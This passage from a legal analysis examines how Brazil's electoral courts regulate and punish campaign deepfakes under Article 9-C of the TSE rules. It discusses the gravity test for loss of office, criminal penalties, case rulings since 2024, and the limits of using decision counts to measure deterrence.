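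§ 2 can be defended as applying existing law, because it does not take away office for just any violation. It treats a deepfake as one way of committing an existing offense, and the lawsuit, the gravity test and the penalty all come from Complementary Law 64/1990. The TSE removed Francischini from office under Article 22 of that law years before Article 9-C existed. But this defense works only if a violation must still pass the gravity test, so it is incompatible with reading § 2 as making the penalty automatic.

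Article 105 literally refers to the sanctions in "this Law", meaning Law 9,504, while the AIJE penalties are in another statute. This is a minor problem, because it would be strange if the TSE couldn't refer in a resolution to a penalty that Congress had enacted.

Another possible defense is Article 57-J of Law 9,504, which the TSE cited alongside Article 105 when it adopted the ban. In it, Congress directed the TSE to regulate online campaigning according to the technology available at each election. Costa and Rais, also writing in the commentary, note that Article 57-J does not repeat the limits in Article 105 and call it one of the largest delegations Congress has made to the electoral courts.

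Article 57-J is a decent basis for the ban, at least online, but a much weaker one for loss of office, because it covers the law's provisions on internet campaigning, and Congress put the penalties for abuse of power in a different statute. The article's silence about sanctions is also weak support for a power to create them. Goltzman's preferred justification is that the TSE has temporarily filled a gap left by Congress. That explains why the court acted, but it doesn't show that the court had the power to act.

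The Supreme Court's ruling in ADI 7261 strengthens the case for the ban. The ruling concerned a 2022 TSE resolution against disinformation about the electoral process, which sped up removal orders and let the TSE fine platforms and suspend accounts. In October 2022 the Supreme Court refused to suspend the resolution. In his opinion, Edson Fachin found no plausible case that the TSE had usurped the power to legislate, denied that the resolution was prior censorship and called for deference to the TSE in running elections. The Supreme Court later upheld the resolution.

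The resolution at issue in ADI 7261 did not take away anyone's registration or mandate. The ruling therefore supports the TSE's power to prohibit content and have it removed, but it doesn't settle whether the TSE can make every violation punishable by loss of office. Courts don't need to answer that question if they apply § 2 together with the gravity requirement.

### The criminal route

A deepfake can also lead to criminal charges. Article 323 of the Electoral Code makes it a crime to knowingly spread false claims about parties or candidates that could influence voters. The penalty is two months to one year of detention, or a fine of 120 to 150 *dias-multa*, units whose monetary value a judge sets. Paragraph 1 of the article (§ 1), which Article 9-C cites, applies the same penalty to offenses involving untrue videos.

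The sentence rises by a third to a half if the offender uses the internet or social media, or if the offense involves contempt for a woman's sex, color, race or ethnicity. Prosecutors must bring a separate criminal case. A flattering AI video with an accurate script might violate Article 9-C without being a crime.

### A fake two days before the vote

Suppose that, under the rules now in force, a candidate for mayor in a town of 50,000 voters posts a realistic deepfake video on the Friday before a Sunday election. In the video, a rival admits to taking bribes. The confession is false, and the post also breaks the 2026 blackout on new AI content around the vote.

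If a mayoral candidate posts a deepfake video, a rival should file a complaint immediately, because the deadline under TSE case law is generally election day. A local judge could order the platform to remove the video that evening. If the candidate insists that the recording is genuine, the judge could shift the burden of proof under Article 9-I. The candidate would probably be fined up to R$30,000, an amount they might accept to become mayor.

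The rival can also file an AIJE at any time until certification in December, and must sue the candidate's running mate as well, since both could lose office. The false confession and the timing, which left the rival almost no chance to respond, make the conduct highly reprehensible. The court would then consider how many people saw the video. If 30,000 people in the town saw it before voting, the court would probably find the violation grave. If the platform removed it after 200 views, the court might well decide that the fine was enough. On the automatic reading, the candidate would lose registration or office regardless of the number of views.

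If the candidate won the election and then lost the AIJE, the court would revoke the diplomas of the mayor and deputy mayor and annul their votes. The town would normally then hold a new election. The candidate would also be ineligible to run for office for eight years, a penalty that applies even to a candidate who lost the election. An appeal to the TRE suspends a local judge's order to remove someone from office, so the mayor could govern for some time before having to leave.

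## How courts have applied the rule since 2024

Courts have mostly enforced Article 9-C by ordering posts removed and fining the people who published them. A local judge in Minas Gerais ordered loss of office over a suspected deepfake, but the regional court annulled the judgment. Judges have also added their own conditions. One court accepted that a video was fake but dismissed the case because there was no evidence that many people had seen it.

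### What the surveys counted

The electoral courts have issued 403 decisions on deepfakes since 2020, according to a September 2026 survey by an elections observatory at IDP and the legal search company Jusbrasil. Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* reports a 356% rise in 2026. If the survey covers both 2026 and the period it was compared with, the earlier period had at most 72 decisions and 2026 had at most about 330.

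The rise would be unsurprising if measured from 2025, when Brazil held no regular elections, but much more striking if measured from 2024, when more than 5,500 municipalities voted and far more candidates ran than in 2026.

The count of 403 starts four years before the ban and doesn't show how many plaintiffs won. One dispute can also produce several decisions, as the Fortaleza case did on its way to the full TSE.

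The choice of search terms also makes a big difference. Leite and Azeredo (2025), in *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024*, searched for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in TRE rulings from March to December 2024. They found 310 rulings at this one level of the court system, even though they left out decisions by single judges. Not all of the 310 dealt with the new rules. They discuss in more depth eight that did, which helps show how judges reason but not how often they find a violation.

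In *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras*, Santano studied short TikTok videos that observers from Transparência Eleitoral Brasil, an election-monitoring group she coordinates, collected from 4 September to 28 October 2024. The observers searched for keywords, followed 975 accounts and ran suspicious clips through a detection tool. They chose TikTok after Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to track public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

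The observers identified 20 suspected AI videos. Most were satirical, and none had a wide impact. Santano concludes that the results confirm the initial effectiveness of the TSE's rules, but the evidence is too weak to support this. The study has no comparison with an election without the rules, and people had to find much of the material by hand, a limitation she acknowledges. It also did not cover WhatsApp, which features in half of the rulings Leite and Azeredo discuss.

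### Fake endorsements and fake confessions

In São Paulo state, a video used AI to make Donald Trump appear to back a coalition's candidate. The coalition appealed against the resulting fine, but André Mendonça, ruling alone at the TSE in 2025, upheld the fine. In May 2025 Floriano de Azevedo Marques, also ruling alone, upheld a decision against an Instagram video from Pernambuco that altered a person's image and voice. The TSE's Fortaleza judgment, which relies on both rulings, does not include the defendants' arguments or the amount of any fine.

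In a case from Pocinhos, a town in Paraíba, a city council candidate posted an Instagram story in September 2024 that looked like a clip from *Jornal Nacional*, a national television news program. Its presenter, William Bonner, appeared to announce that the program had found the best council candidate of 2024 and to tell viewers to memorize her name and number for election day.

TRE-PB's *Recurso Eleitoral 0600301-76.2024.6.15.0050* (2025) sets out her defence:

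- She was too busy campaigning to notice that the clip was artificial.
- It was online for only 24 hours and could not have affected the election.
- No statute provides a fine for deepfakes, and she had not posted anonymously.
- The rule dated from February 2024, and under the Constitution changes to the electoral process do not apply to elections held within a year.

The court unanimously upheld a fine of R$6,500 in September 2025, almost a year after the vote. It held that a candidate is responsible for her campaign's advertising even if she didn't mean to deceive anyone. Its reply to the constitutional argument is weak because it quoted Alexandre de Moraes's reasoning from the 2022 cases, where only the penalty was new. In Pocinhos, the ban itself was new. The court could have argued that a fabricated endorsement was already unlawful disinformation, but it didn't do so explicitly.

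TRE-PB also states that courts can fine campaigns for breaking the labelling rule in Article 9-B, but Carvalho and Goltzman say courts can't. The two precedents TRE-PB quotes on this point concern false claims, not missing labels, so they don't settle the disagreement.

People who are not candidates can face larger fines. In Ipojuca, Pernambuco, a local judge imposed a R$20,000 fine in a case against two citizens who had shared videos accusing the mayor and a councilwoman running for re-election of crimes including loan-sharking and corruption. The two argued that no expert had shown they made the videos. The rapporteur at the regional electoral court (TRE) replied that sharing them was enough and that anyone could notice the voice manipulation without technical analysis.

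In the passages that Leite and Azeredo quote from her opinion, she called the editing crude when explaining why the court needed no expert, but later condemned the use of "sophisticated" techniques. Under the TSE's September 2026 definition, a judge would have to decide which description applies, because a crudely edited video may fall outside the ban.

The TRE of Maranhão treated the same problem more carefully. An Instagram video used AI audio to make allies of a prospective candidate for mayor of Santa Luzia appear to confess to belonging to his *quadrilha*, a word for both a criminal gang and a festive dance. The court accepted that lawyers might find the editing crude, but it saw a real potential for harm because the video was aimed at a town of 45,160 voters with all levels of education. This reasoning makes sense if the aim is to protect actual voters, but it could make the same video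 lawful in one town and unlawful in another.

Judges have a lot of freedom in setting the fine. In the Fortaleza case, the TSE refused to reduce a fine of R$15,000, citing its case law that a fine within the legal limits is not disproportionate. A judge in Foz do Iguaçu, Paraná, imposed the maximum fine of R$30,000 over an AI video that the campaign had paid to promote. According to TRE-PR, the judge cited the defendant's "countless" repeat offenses and resistance to obeying electoral law. The case then went to the TRE, so the fine may not have been upheld.

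Courts have also applied the article's opening paragraph in some cases. In Pranchita, Paraná, a party added its logo and pictures of its candidates to photographs of an Independence Day parade. The state's TRE found a violation because the edited pictures made teachers, public employees and a church group look like supporters.

### Fakes that courts let pass

Bonner also appeared in the satirical video from Icatu that the TRE of Maranhão refused to punish. In it, he announced that the town's councillors had turned up after being missing for more than three years. The court treated this as biting but legitimate criticism. Both fakes used the same presenter and news program, but the one in Pocinhos told people whom to vote for.

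In São Paulo, Ricardo Nunes posted a video that showed Pablo Marçal, a rival for mayor, as if he were in a prison cell. Marçal argued that the image was fictitious, showed clear signs of AI and would mislead voters. The state's regional electoral court (TRE) found no violation of Article 9-B or the opening paragraph of Article 9-C. It said the video merely overlaid images and did not use AI in a way that could deceive voters.

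A case from Sergipe is harder to reconcile with the text of the rule. A video that circulated in WhatsApp groups used AI to fake the voice of a candidate for mayor, so that he seemed to praise an opponent. The regional electoral court (TRE) accepted that the video was fake. But it saw no evidence that the video had circulated widely enough to upset the election, and it cited Superior Electoral Court (TSE) rulings that messages in WhatsApp groups do not normally count as irregular advertising.

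§ 1 sets no minimum audience, so on a literal reading the Sergipe video was a forbidden deepfake. The court's decision fits better with the September 2026 ruling, which limits the ban to electoral advertising. The outcome can also depend on the group's size and openness. The TRE of Maranhão found illegal early campaigning when someone posted a deepfake of a prospective mayoral candidate in an open group with more than 700 members. In the Ipojuca case, the rapporteur relied partly on WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" tag as evidence that the videos had spread.

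Leite and Azeredo conclude from these rulings that regional judges consider whether AI made the content false or offensive, whether a layperson would spot the fake, how widely it circulated and whether the court needs an expert. § 1 requires digital manipulation but none of these other factors, so in 2024 the regional courts were often applying a narrower rule than the one the TSE had written.

### Has a deepfake cost anyone their office?

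Leite and Azeredo describe one judgment that imposed the penalty in § 2. In an AIJE, a local judge in Minas Gerais found that a city council candidate had misused the media by posting a video supposedly manipulated with AI. She had not won a seat but could have entered the council as a substitute, so the judge ordered that she lose the mandate if she ever took it up. The judge also barred her from running for office for eight years and fined her R$50,000 for disinformation, repeated attacks on a candidate's honor and repeated disobedience of court orders.

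The TRE of Minas Gerais annulled the judgment because no expert had examined the audio. The rapporteur and the regional electoral prosecutor noticed signs of cuts in the video, but the rapporteur could not say with certainty that anyone had falsified the content, much less with AI. She required a detailed forensic examination. The annulment left no loss of office in force, but a court could still convict the candidate again after the examination.

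This is a stricter standard of proof than the one in Ipojuca, where the court ruled without an expert. The difference is reasonable because the candidate in Minas Gerais faced an eight-year ban from running for office over a video that the judges could not classify, while the Ipojuca defendants faced a fine over edits that the rapporteur considered obvious.

Leite and Azeredo's study found no final ruling that took away a candidate's registration or office over a deepfake, but it could have missed one. Their search ended in December 2024, the same month as the deadline for filing an AIJE over that year's elections, and it would have missed local judgments that nobody appealed.

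A councillor in Ijuí, Rio Grande do Sul, lost his *diploma* over a video on his own social media profile, according to TRE-RS's *Recurso Eleitoral 0600813-75.2024.6.21.0023*. The grounds listed at the head of the ruling are disinformation, wide repercussions, gender-based political violence and obscene, discriminatory language. The ruling is not a deepfake precedent, but it suggests that a councillor could lose their seat over a sufficiently vicious fake with a large audience.

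Penalties have been much lighter than § 2 suggests. Under a literal reading of § 2, the candidate in Pocinhos would have lost her registration or mandate, but the court fined her R$6,500, close to the legal minimum. Her opponents had filed only a complaint, not an AIJE, so she could not have lost her registration in that case.

### Cases after the September 2026 ruling

The TSE's ruling on the AI-generated Jair Bolsonaro could affect more than 50 other cases, as Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported on the day of the decision. Those cases involved several kinds of manipulation, including videos that simulated political support and polls that never took place.

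The new definition matters more for the simulated endorsements than for the polls. An invented poll falls under § 1 only if the video also fakes a person, such as a newsreader announcing the numbers. Without one, it could still violate the opening paragraph of Article 9-C.

It is unclear how many of the 50 cases ended in fines or dismissals, or whether rulings during or after the October election changed the definition again. Courts are unlikely to have issued final judgments on loss of office from the 2026 campaign yet, because the period for filing an AIJE runs into December.

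### Why the number of decisions does not measure deterrence

The number of deepfakes punished by courts doesn't show whether the ban is working. A low count could mean that campaigns obeyed the ban, or that they published thousands of deepfakes and nobody sued. A high count is also compatible with either success or failure. Legal databases don't record the deepfakes that campaigns decided against making, such as when a manager drops a plan to clone an opponent's voice.

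The number of deepfake decisions may have risen for reasons other than weak deterrence. The technology has spread. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) reports that a study by the fact-checking agency Lupa found a 308% increase. People have also become more willing to sue over online campaigning in general. Spagnuolo (2026), in *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026*, counted more than 9,500 cases on disinformation and digital advertising by 3 October, against 3,400 in the same period of 2022. Deepfake decisions would probably have increased even if the ban had discouraged many campaigns from using deepfakes.

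Lupa's VigIA project identified 554 deepfakes among 920 pieces of AI content it analyzed during the 2026 campaign, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026). Most of the posts lacked the label that the electoral rules require. The IDP and Jusbrasil survey found fewer than 554 decisions since 2020, so many deepfakes probably never reach a judge.

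The ban did not stop people from publishing deepfakes, although fact-checkers may use the word more broadly than the TSE now does. To find out whether the ban reduced their number, researchers would need to estimate how many would have appeared without it. Comparing 2026 with an election before the ban would not be enough, because convincing fakes became much easier to make in between.
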